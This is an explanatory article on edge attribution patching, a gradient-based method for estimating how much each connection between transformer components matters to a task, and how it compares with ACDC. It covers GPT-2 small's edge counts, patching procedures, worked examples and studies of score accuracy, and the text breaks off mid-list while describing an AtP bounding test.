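# Edge attribution patching and how far gradients can trace effects through a transformer

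## Edges in a transformer and how patching measures them

Edge attribution patching estimates how much a transformer's behaviour on a chosen task depends on each connection between two of its components. Transformers are the architecture of today's language models, and the method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) proposed the method as a fast substitute for an experiment that researchers had been running one connection at a time, in which they fed a connection the wrong information and observed what happened to the output.

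The usual aim is to find a circuit, a small subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a simple grammatical skill to 26 components of GPT-2 small. OpenAI released that model in 2019, and much of the work on circuits uses it because it is tiny by current standards, with few enough parts to count.

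### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model processes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

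At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each head and each MLP takes the stream as input, computes a vector of its own and adds that vector to the stream. Nothing gets overwritten. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out:

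stream before layer ℓ = embedding + outputs of all heads and MLPs in layers 1 to ℓ − 1

This is why a head in layer 1 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Its output is still one term of the sum that layer 9 takes as input, and nothing in layers 2 to 8 has to pass it on. A component in between can cancel the term by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. They also expressed the link between two distant layers as "virtual weights", the product of the matrix that produces the earlier component's output and the matrix that the later component applies to its input. Transformers rescale the stream (layer normalisation) before each component uses it, but researchers usually treat the rescaling as part of the receiving component, so what arrives is still a sum.

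With the stream written out this way, we can treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge directly connects the output of one node, the source, to the input of a later node, the target.

An attention head needs three edges from each source, because it uses the stream in three ways. It computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from the current position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight the head gives to that key's position. The head then averages the values with those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, while the values determine what it copies. An earlier node may strongly affect the head's query without affecting its values at all, so researchers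 treat the three inputs as separate edges.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. The 144 heads, 12 MLPs, embedding and output make 158 nodes. Each layer contributes 13 sources of edges, which are its heads and its MLP. A head in layer ℓ can receive input from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. The MLP in layer ℓ can also receive input from that layer's 12 heads, since it comes after them.

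| Target | Incoming edges | Sum over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 heads in layer ℓ | 12 × 3 × [1 + 13(ℓ − 1)] | 36 × (12 + 13 × 66) = 31,320 |
| MLP in layer ℓ | 1 + 13(ℓ − 1) + 12 = 13ℓ | 13 × 78 = 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 13 × 12 | 157 |
| All targets | | 32,491 |

(The 66 is 0 + 1 + … + 11, and the 78 is 1 + 2 + … + 12.) *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups the edges differently but reaches the same total, with 28,512 of them running from one attention head to another. These make up most of the total because each layer has twelve heads and each head has three inputs.

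Most of these edges are long, meaning they connect layers at least two apart. The 12 layers form 55 such pairs. In each pair, the earlier layer has 13 sources and the later layer has 37 inputs (36 for the heads and one for the MLP), which gives 13 × 37 = 481 edges. Even without the edges from the embedding or into the output, the 55 pairs contain 26,455 edges, or 81% of the total.

The count of 32,491 edges is for a graph in which each node's output covers all token positions. A finer graph gives each position its own copy of every node. For prompts of the kind described below, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 593,000 edges in the finer graph for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

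### A pair of prompts and a number to watch

An edge's importance depends on which behaviour is being measured. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The metric, the number used to measure the behaviour, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this form, GPT-2 small scored 3.56 on average and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

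This sentence is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt is the same text with a small change that removes the reason for the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Neither "Mary" nor "John" then repeats, so the model assigns them about equal probability and the metric drops to around zero. Everything else stays the same, including the number of tokens, so every internal vector in one run has a counterpart in the other.

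That counterpart makes activation patching possible. The procedure takes three runs, or forward passes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one node's output with the stored corrupted one. Let all later nodes recompute, and record the metric.

The node's measured effect is the change in the metric between steps 2 and 3. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Patching can also go in the opposite direction, placing a clean value into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes corrupting a clean run as testing whether the node is necessary, and restoring a corrupted run as testing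 whether it is sufficient. Edge attribution patching normally estimates the effect of corrupting a clean run.

The choice of replacement value affects the ranking. Some researchers insert zeros or the node's average output instead of a value from a matched prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares the importance of single components under these choices on the indirect-object task. The ranking from average values had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from matched prompts, while the ranking from zeros had a correlation of only 0.59. Later nodes may never receive an output of zero in normal use, in which case the experiment partly measures the disruption caused by unfamiliar input.

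### From nodes to edges

Patching a node changes the input to all later nodes, while patching an edge changes only what its target node receives from its source node. The experimenter takes the target's clean input, subtracts the source's clean output, adds the source's corrupted output, and runs the rest of the model. If the target is a head, the swap affects only one of its query, key and value inputs. Every other target of the source still receives the source's clean output. Patching all of a node's outgoing edges together gives the same result as patching the node.

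The idea comes from path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find out which heads act on which. They started at the output and found three heads in the late layers whose direct connection to the logits mattered most for the right answer. These were heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). To find what those heads depended on, they patched the connections into their queries and found four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer the late heads away from the repeated name. The connection from head 7.3 to head 9.6 is an example of a long edge, since the heads are two layers apart.

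Their procedure differed from edge patching only in how it treated MLPs. It froze every other attention head at its clean value but let the MLPs recompute, so it counted a route from one head through an MLP to another head as direct. In the graph of 32,491 edges, the MLP is its own node, so that route consists of two edges. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues later extended the technique to any set of routes from input to output in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023).

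### Direct, mediated and total effects

Three nodes in successive layers, A, B and C, illustrate what "direct" means. A's output enters both B and C, and B's output enters C. A can therefore influence C directly through the residual stream or indirectly by changing B's output.

Suppose each output is a single number. A outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and B outputs minus half of what it receives from A. On the clean prompt, C receives 2 from A and −1 from B, for a total of 1. Corrupting A changes its output from 2 to 0.

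- The direct effect is the change at C when B keeps its clean output. C receives 0 − 1 = −1, a change of −2.
- The mediated effect is the change that arrives only through B. C still gets A's clean 2, but B responds to the corrupted value and outputs 0. C receives 2, a change of +1.
- The total effect is the change when the corrupted value goes everywhere. C receives 0, a change of −1.

The direct effect here is twice as large as the total effect, because the effect through B cancels half of the direct one. The direct effect and the effect through B add up exactly to the total at C's input, since that input is a sum. They may not add up at C's output, because C may apply a nonlinear function to its input.

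With more layers the mediated part splits into many routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write out a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, as

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are copies of the same input, one for each route through the network. Two layers give four routes, and every further layer doubles the number.

An edge's measured effect combines a direct effect and a total effect. The source's effect on the target is strictly direct, because the intermediate nodes stay at their clean values. The effect of the target's altered input on the metric is total, because the metric is measured at the model's output, after the target's changed output has passed through everything downstream. How much A influences C is therefore different from how much the edge from A to C matters for the answer, since A can change C a great deal in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

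### Searching edge by edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this kind of experiment into an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it feeds the incoming edges their corrupted values one at a time and compares the model's predictions with those of the intact model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

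ACDC's decision about each edge depends on the edges it has already cut, so it does not score every edge in an otherwise clean model. Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order of testing changed the result. A smaller threshold τ keeps more edges, but the method does not determine the right value.

Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to several tasks that researchers had already analysed by hand, and Syed and colleagues reused three of them to test edge attribution patching. Indirect object identification is the task with Mary and John. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer with no MLPs has to continue the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the metric is the probability of two-digit endings above 17 minus the probability of the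 rest. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges on this task, all of which belonged to the circuit that people had found by hand.

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, as Atkinson and Prakash (2024) note in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Because it tests each edge once, the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer multiplies the edges by about sixteen, and each pass through the larger model also takes longer. At one pass a second, GPT-2 small would take nine hours and the position-by-position graph of Llama-3-8B almost ten months. Syed and colleagues measured edges individually only on the small docstring model, because doing so on GPT-2 small took too much compute for them. ACDC is still used on small models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits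 from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all from Pythia, a family of open language models.

### Checking a circuit

Once a method has proposed a circuit, one can ask how much of the behaviour it preserves. Run the model on the clean prompt and give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source outputs in this run, which may differ from its clean output, since some of the source's own inputs are now corrupted. Then record the metric. Hanna and colleagues normalise the result as

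faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's metric on the clean prompts and b′ its metric on the corrupted ones. If b is 3.56, b′ is 0 and the circuit gives 3.0, the faithfulness is 0.84. A circuit that does no better than the corrupted model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible. GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the right name, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model on the metric. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges, though researchers disagree about how much such a score proves.

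### Gradients as a shortcut

The cost of measuring edges one by one comes from having to make each change to see its result. A gradient allows a prediction without making the change. For a function of one number, the gradient is its slope, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves slightly. For a metric that depends on a vector, the gradient is a list of such slopes, one for each coordinate. The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole step:

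change in metric ≈ gradient · (new vector − old vector)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6. For a step of 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 and the true change is 0.61. For a step of 2, the estimate is 12 and the true change is 16. The estimate is exact for a linear function and gets worse as the function curves and the step grows. Replacing a node's output with its corrupted counterpart is often a large step.

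A single backward pass, the procedure also used to train these networks, computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every node's input. Edge attribution patching combines these gradients with the stored clean and corrupted outputs to estimate the effects of all 32,491 edges from two forward passes and one backward pass.

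## How edge attribution patching scores every edge at once

Researchers first used the gradient shortcut to score nodes. In 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described a method that he had begun with colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It estimates the effect of patching a node as

node score = (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient of the metric at the node's output

Two forward passes supply the outputs, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all nodes. Nanda calculated how much compute this saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses the equivalent of about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction.

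In his experiments, Nanda reversed the direction of the formula above, taking the gradient on the corrupted run and estimating the effect of inserting clean values. The algebra is the same, but the estimates differ because the gradient is evaluated at a different point.

His post also contained the formula for edges and a heat map of scores for pairs of heads on the indirect-object task. A few pairs stood out, and the strongest included some of the connections Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues therefore credit edge attribution patching to Nanda. Syed and colleagues named the method, turned it into an algorithm for finding circuits, and compared it with ACDC.

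### The score of a single edge

Take an edge from a source u to a target v. The source outputs the vector z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. If x is the target's clean input, patching the edge changes it to

x + (z′ − z)

Applying the first-order estimate to this change gives

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · g

where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean run. The dot product covers every coordinate at every token position. Leaving out the sum over positions gives a separate score for each position, without any more passes through the model.

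The gradient g is taken with respect to v's input alone, though it is easy to confuse with the gradient of the residual stream. The stream also feeds many other nodes, so its gradient includes effects that never pass through v. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the stream that only v receives, while everything else gets the original. Then g is the gradient with respect to the copy, and it includes all routes from v to the output but none that bypass v. The score therefore estimates the same combination of direct and total effects that edge patching measures.

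A negative score means corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge supports the right answer. On the indirect-object task, Syed and colleagues found an average score of −0.09 for edges from the late heads that promote the right name, and +0.31 for edges from the heads that suppress it. Hanna and colleagues multiply the metric by −1 to turn it into a loss, so their supporting edges have positive scores.

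### Why one backward pass is enough

All edges into a target v share the same gradient g, so the formula doesn't need a separate gradient for each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They share it because v's input is a plain sum of terms from its sources. A slight increase in one coordinate of any term raises that coordinate of the input by the same amount, so the metric responds in the same way whichever source changed. Only z′ − z differs between the edges into v.

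GPT-2 small has 445 inputs that need a gradient: a query, key and value input for each of 144 heads, one input for each of 12 MLPs, and the final output. Its 157 sources are the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. A single matrix multiplication of the 157 differences with the 445 gradients gives 69,865 dot products. The edge scores are the 32,491 dot products in which the source comes before the target. The rest are discarded because they pair a source with a target that cannot receive its output.

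A backward pass already computes most of what is needed, since it finds gradients at each step from the output back to the input. For an attention head, standard software returns the gradient with respect to the query vector, and multiplying this by the head's query matrix gives the gradient at its query input. Layer normalisation complicates the calculation because it divides the stream by a factor that depends on the stream itself. Nanda holds that factor fixed at its value in the run.

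The length of an edge makes no difference to any of this. Ten layers lie between a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 12, but the edge between the two heads bypasses them, so the score contains no derivatives through those layers. At each position it takes one dot product of two vectors with 768 numbers each, exactly as for neighbouring layers. (This holds only for the direct connection. The influence of one node on another by all routes is a harder quantity to estimate.)

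Because every score is a dot product, scores can be added up. Nanda points out that the scores of all edges into a target sum to the score for corrupting its whole input. The scores of all edges out of a source likewise sum to the source's node score, since the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. Positive and negative edge scores can cancel in this sum, which is one reason to score edges even when nodes would be simpler. For example, a head whose only two outgoing edges score +0.5 and −0.5 has a node score of zero, so a ranking of nodes would put it last.

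### An example with two sources

Suppose A and B both feed C, and each outputs a vector of two numbers. On the clean prompt A outputs (2, 0) and B outputs (1, 1), so C receives (3, 1). On the corrupted prompt A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (2, 3). C squares the first number it receives and subtracts twice the second, and the result is the metric:

M = x₁² − 2x₂

On the clean prompt, M = 9 − 2 = 7. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁ = 6, and the slope with respect to x₂ is −2, so g = (6, −2) for both edges.

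| Edge | Change in the source's output | Score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | (−1, 0) | 6 × (−1) + (−2) × 0 = −6 | 2 − 7 = −5 |
| B → C | (1, 2) | 6 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = +2 | 10 − 7 = +3 |

To measure the first edge, we give C the input (2, 1), and M becomes 4 − 2 = 2. For the second, we give it (4, 3), and M becomes 16 − 6 = 10. Both scores have the right sign and rank the edges correctly, but each is off by 1 because the slope of x₁² changes as x₁ changes.

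B's output changes more than A's, yet its edge gets the smaller score. The change in B's first number raises the metric and the change in its second number lowers it, so their effects partly cancel. A large change in a direction the metric hardly depends on gets a low score.

### From scores to a circuit

The full procedure, as Syed and colleagues use it, goes as follows.

1. Choose a metric and a set of prompt pairs, each with a clean and a corrupted prompt of the same length.
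2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every source.
3. Run it on the clean prompts, store the same outputs and compute the metric.
4. Run one backward pass from the metric and store the gradient at every target's input.
5. For each pair and each edge, take the dot product of the source's change and the target's gradient.
6. Average each edge's scores over the pairs and take the absolute value.
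7. Sort the edges and keep the top k.

Prompts can go through the model in batches, but step 5 has to come before step 6 because each pair has its own changes and gradients, and the average of their products generally differs from the product of their averages.

Step 6 averages an edge's scores over the prompts before taking the absolute value. If an edge raises the metric on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, its average is zero and it drops out of the circuit. Taking absolute values first would keep it, as Conmy and colleagues did with a similar score for nodes.

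Step 6 removes the sign so that the circuit also keeps the heads that push against the right answer, which Hanna and colleagues consider a real part of the model's behavior. Without the sign, it doesn't matter whether one subtracts clean from corrupted or corrupted from clean. Syed and colleagues' code does one and a later replication does the other, according to *Edge Attribution Patching*, a documentation page for the open-source library AutoCircuit.

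The number k is a free choice, like the threshold τ in ACDC. You can set a cutoff on the scores instead, but a cutoff that suits one task won't work for another. Syed and colleagues drew their example circuits with cutoffs of 0.077 for the indirect-object task, 0.244 for the docstring task and 0.009 for the greater-than task. The greater-than cutoff is so low partly because that task's metric is a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, whereas logits are unbounded.

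Keeping the top k edges can leave some that can't affect the output, because they lead into a head whose outgoing edges were all dropped. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backwards from the output node. At each step, they consider every edge that leads into a node already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source node if that is new. Every node in the circuit therefore has a path to the output.

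Some nodes may still have no path from the input, so Hanna and colleagues remove those afterwards, along with their edges. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, this removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits they had built from edge attribution scores, and reduced a 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. Growing the circuit forwards from the embedding would give every node a path from the input, but could leave some with no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues add that finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist.

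### The same score as the gradient of a mask

Miller (2024), in *How To Do Patching Fast*, gives another way to compute the scores, which he built into the AutoCircuit library. Each edge gets a number m, its mask, and the target receives

z + m(z′ − z)

from that source. With m = 0 the edge carries its clean value and with m = 1 its corrupted one. Set all masks to 0, run the model on the clean prompt, and take the gradient of the metric with respect to the masks. By the chain rule, the slope for each mask is (z′ − z) · g, which is the edge's score.

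In the example above, the masks turn the metric into

M = (3 − m_A + m_B)² − 2(1 + 2m_B)

At m_A = m_B = 0, the slope is −6 with respect to m_A and 6 − 4 = 2 with respect to m_B, as before.

As a mask m goes from 0 to 1, the metric follows a curve. The measured effect is the total change in the metric over that range. The score estimates this effect and equals the slope of the curve at m = 0.

The masks also make the method easier to implement, because ordinary automatic differentiation returns the finished scores and nobody has to collect gradients at the inputs of heads by hand. The same code can actually patch an edge by setting its mask to 1, patch many edges in one pass, or set a mask to a value between 0 and 1. It can also train the masks by gradient descent to find a circuit directly, an approach Miller credits to earlier work by Li and colleagues.

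### A metric with no slope

Conmy and colleagues recommended the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact model's predictions as the measure for ACDC. It works for any next-token prediction and doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers. Unlike the logit difference, it also can't reward a circuit for doing the task better than the full model.

With this measure, edge attribution patching gives every edge a score of exactly zero. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same, as they are on the clean run. The clean run is therefore at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. Specifically, if p is the clean model's probability for a token and q is the patched model's, the slope of the divergence with respect to that token's logit is q − p. This is zero for every token when nothing has been patched, and backpropagation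 computes all the other gradients in the model from these.

The information is missing only at the starting point, so ACDC doesn't have this problem. It measures the divergence after making the change, when the divergence has already risen.

Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using the task metrics instead. The logit difference has a constant slope of +1 for one name's logit and −1 for the other's, so there is always a gradient to backpropagate. But someone has to decide which answers count, which is easy for "Mary" and "John" and harder for open-ended text.

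Another solution is to keep the divergence and take the gradient somewhere else. On the corrupted prompt the model's predictions differ from the clean ones, so q − p is no longer zero. Nanda's version of the method, with its gradient from the corrupted run, would work here without changes. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, at Nanda's suggestion:

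score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ½(g on the clean run + g on the corrupted run)

This takes one more backward pass. Their main method averages gradients over several blends of the two inputs, which also gives the divergence a usable gradient. They designed it for the more general problem of gradients that are close to zero on the clean run even though the edge matters.

### The comparison with ACDC

To check whether the scores pick out the right edges, Syed and colleagues compared them with the hand-found circuits for the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks, which Conmy and colleagues had already converted into lists of edges. Finding a circuit then means classifying each edge as on the list or not.

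For a circuit of a given size, the true-positive rate is the share of the listed edges that the method found, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included. Plotting the first against the second as the size varies gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it summarises the method's performance. An area of 1 means that every listed edge ranks above every other edge, and random ranking gives about 0.5. Edge attribution patching produces the whole curve from one set of scores by varying k, whereas ACDC needs a new run for each threshold.

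Edge attribution patching had the largest area on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on the docstring task. The middle columns of the table give areas that Conmy and colleagues reported earlier for ACDC and for a method that scores nodes.

| Task | Edges in the hand-found circuit | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with task metric | Node scores | Best method in Syed and colleagues' test |
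|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 | Edge attribution patching |
| Greater-than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 | Edge attribution patching |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 | ACDC with KL divergence |

ACDC's performance depends heavily on its metric. With the task metric, it did worse than chance on the greater-than task. The basic form of edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence, but it did best on two of the three tasks with the kind of metric that works poorly for ACDC.

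The column of node scores comes from nearly the same method. Conmy and colleagues adapted a technique for shrinking networks, which ranks nodes and keeps all edges between the top ones. They noted that its score is the same as attribution patching apart from the absolute value. It did worse than ACDC with the divergence on all three tasks. Scoring edges instead of nodes, as Conmy suggested, probably accounts for much of the improvement.

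The score distributions are consistent with these results. On the indirect-object task, the scores of edges in the hand-found circuit had a standard deviation of 0.140, about 17 times that of the other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The ratio of standard deviations was about 12 on the greater-than task and just under 4 on the docstring task, where ACDC did better.

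The strength of the comparison depends on the hand-found circuits, which are less certain than the word "found" suggests. Wang and colleagues had sorted the heads for the indirect-object task into groups and described which groups feed which. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all connections between those heads and the MLPs. Many of the 1,041 edges are therefore listed because of how the heads were grouped, rather than because someone tested them.

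The docstring circuit has a worse problem. The researchers who described it had no software for patching single edges, so its 37 edges were partly their best guess. When Conmy and colleagues left only those edges intact, the average logit difference fell from 0.48 to −1.6, so on average the model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. A method could therefore recover this list perfectly and still find a circuit that can't do the task. The other two circuits keep most of the full model's performance. The indirect-object circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and the greater-than circuit has a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%.

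I therefore take the result to show that, on three small tasks, edge attribution patching is about as good as ACDC at finding edges that people also found.

That is still a strong result, given that measuring every edge of GPT-2 small takes about 8,000 times as much computation as scoring them all with gradients. In practice, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 indirect-object prompts in 8 minutes on one data-centre GPU, using a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Some of their runs on the finer graph took several hours. The 2024 version of Syed and colleagues' paper no longer describes the computation ACDC needs as exponential.

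### Running ACDC on what is left

Edge attribution patching and ACDC can also be used in sequence. Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching to discard the lowest-scoring edges of the docstring model, then ran ACDC on the rest, varying both thresholds independently. The combination recovered the circuit found by hand better than edge attribution patching alone, and they recommend this order for future work.

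The gradient scores narrow down the edges, and ACDC then tests the remaining ones by corrupting them. If the first step leaves 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, ACDC needs about 1,000 passes instead of 32,491. The second step can also catch edges whose gradient scores were too high. Syed and colleagues found several of these in the docstring model. As they moved such an edge towards its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

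But ACDC can only remove edges, so if an important edge gets a score near zero, the first step discards it and ACDC never tests it. Nanda likewise notes that when attribution patching is used to decide what to test, a false positive adds one extra experiment, while a missed component may never be found. Keeping more edges in the first step reduces this risk, but it doesn't help when an edge's gradient is zero, because that edge ranks at the bottom no matter how important it is.

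## How closely the scores match measured effects

The most direct way to check attribution scores is to patch each edge and compare its score with the measured effect. Syed and colleagues did this on the docstring model and fitted a straight line to the results. The line accounts for 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27), and the correlation is about 0.52. They called this fairly weak and found it surprising.

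The line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that the scores overstate effects by about a factor of two. The slope alone doesn't support that. In ordinary least squares, the slope for predicting measured effects from scores and the slope for predicting scores from measured effects multiply to R², which is 0.27 here. The second slope is therefore 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the scores understate effects. Both slopes are low because the points scatter widely. The scores and measured effects have almost the same spread, with standard deviations in a ratio of about 1.02.

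Some edges have scores that are far too large because the metric levels off as the edges move towards their corrupted values. For the most extreme edge, corruption raised the logit difference only slightly. Syed and colleagues found that all the outliers they examined start at the embedding. They suggest that blends of embeddings are unusual inputs for the model, since a point halfway between two tokens' embeddings corresponds to no token. They did not see the same levelling-off for edges between other components.

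### How a poor estimate can rank well

Finding a circuit only requires important edges to rank above unimportant ones. Suppose ten edges have measured effects of 1 through 10, and the scores are exact except that the last edge gets 100 instead of 10. R² is then 0.35, although the ranking is perfect.

The most extreme docstring outlier was probably more harmful, because its measured effect was small and its high score would have put it in the circuit in place of an edge that belonged there.

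The weak correlation also comes from the docstring model, while both tasks on which edge attribution patching beat ACDC used GPT-2 small. The scores may be more accurate on GPT-2 small than an R² of 0.27 suggests, but Syed and colleagues' experiments don't show whether they are.

Tests on nodes are more common because they take much less compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, compared with 32,491 edges. Node tests are indirect evidence about edges, since a node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If one edge's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the node's score can still be right.

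*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares node scores with measured effects for 14 model-task pairs, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. It measures errors in magnitude by averaging the absolute score errors of the five nodes with the largest measured effects, then dividing by the range of the measured effects.

| Task | Corruption | Models | Error on the top five nodes |
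|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Swapped names | 5 | 15–22% |
| Greater-than | Random token | 4 | 7–44% |
| Factual recall | Random token | 5 | 42–69% |

The errors are largest on factual recall, but even there the scores can put most pairs of nodes in the right order. On Gemma-2-2B, the error on this task was 52% and Kendall's τ was 0.72. Kendall's τ is the share of node pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.72 means that about 86% of pairs were in the right order. The lowest τ that Zhang and Wang found was 0.35, on Pythia-410M, which means that about 68% of pairs were in the right order.

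An error in a score changes the circuit only if it moves a component across the cutoff. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects. It missed head 4.11, which had the seventh-largest effect, because the head's score was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found almost the reverse of the Gemma result in a much larger model. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, scores and measured effects correlated at 0.98, but their ranks correlated at only 0.60. The heads ranked highest by score and by measured effect still overlapped by 95% in the top 20 and 90% in the top 50. The rank correlation is probably low because most heads hardly affect the behaviour, so tiny errors change their order, which doesn't matter to someone who keeps only the top 50.

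### Finding the largest effects in Pythia

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reported the first systematic test of attribution patching. It used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with separate experiments on attention nodes (the query, key, value and output of each head) and on single MLP neurons. Each node had a separate copy at every token position, so the number of nodes grew with the length of the prompt. Counted this way, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

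The cost of verified recall is the number of forward passes needed to find the K nodes with the largest measured effects, including the passes used to compute the scores. This measure is for a researcher who uses the scores as a first filter, then patches nodes one by one from the top of the ranking to verify them. A perfect ranking that took no passes to compute would need K passes.

Under this measure, each false positive adds only one pass. But if the node with the fifth-largest effect ranks 3,000th, finding the top five takes about 3,000 passes. False positives add many passes only when there are enough of them to push important nodes far down the list.

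The measure suits the purpose of Kramár and colleagues, but they did not count false alarms or test how close the estimated effects were to the measured ones, both of which matter to anyone who uses the scores without verifying them. The results are therefore compatible with the weak correlation on the docstring model.

The first tests used prompt pairs chosen to involve a fairly specific part of the model. In the neuron test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. The test of attention nodes used an indirect-object sentence. On Pythia-12B, attribution patching found the most important nodes with less compute than any of the alternatives tested, including patching nodes in random order and patching them in blocks to find which blocks were worth searching.

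Such pairs may be the easiest case, since the clean and corrupted prompts differ in only a few places. So Kramár and colleagues also tried two unrelated pieces of text, one about a festival and one about rules and regulations. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on these. They take this as tentative evidence that the method doesn't need a carefully matched corrupted prompt.

The direction of patching mattered more. The ranking looked notably worse when the researchers inserted clean values into a corrupted run on the indirect-object task, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Nanda patched in this direction in his original experiments.

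Many of the nodes the scores missed were queries and keys. The attention weights they feed into can saturate, which leaves a gradient near zero. Kramár and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing the weights, and their improved method, AtP*, combines this correction with another for effects that cancel. The problem probably matters for edges too, since 20,880 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small (64%) lead into a query or key input.

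### Bounding what the ranking missed

After verifying the nodes at the top of the list, a researcher still doesn't know whether an important node is ranked lower. Kramár and colleagues devised a test that puts an upper bound on the size of such a missed effect, without patching every node separately.

1. Give each node a small chance, such as 1%, of being in a random subset.
2. Patch all the nodes in that subset at once and record the change in the metric.
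3. Repeat this with many random subsets.
4. For each node, subtract the average change in the runs that left it alone from the average change in the runs that patched it.

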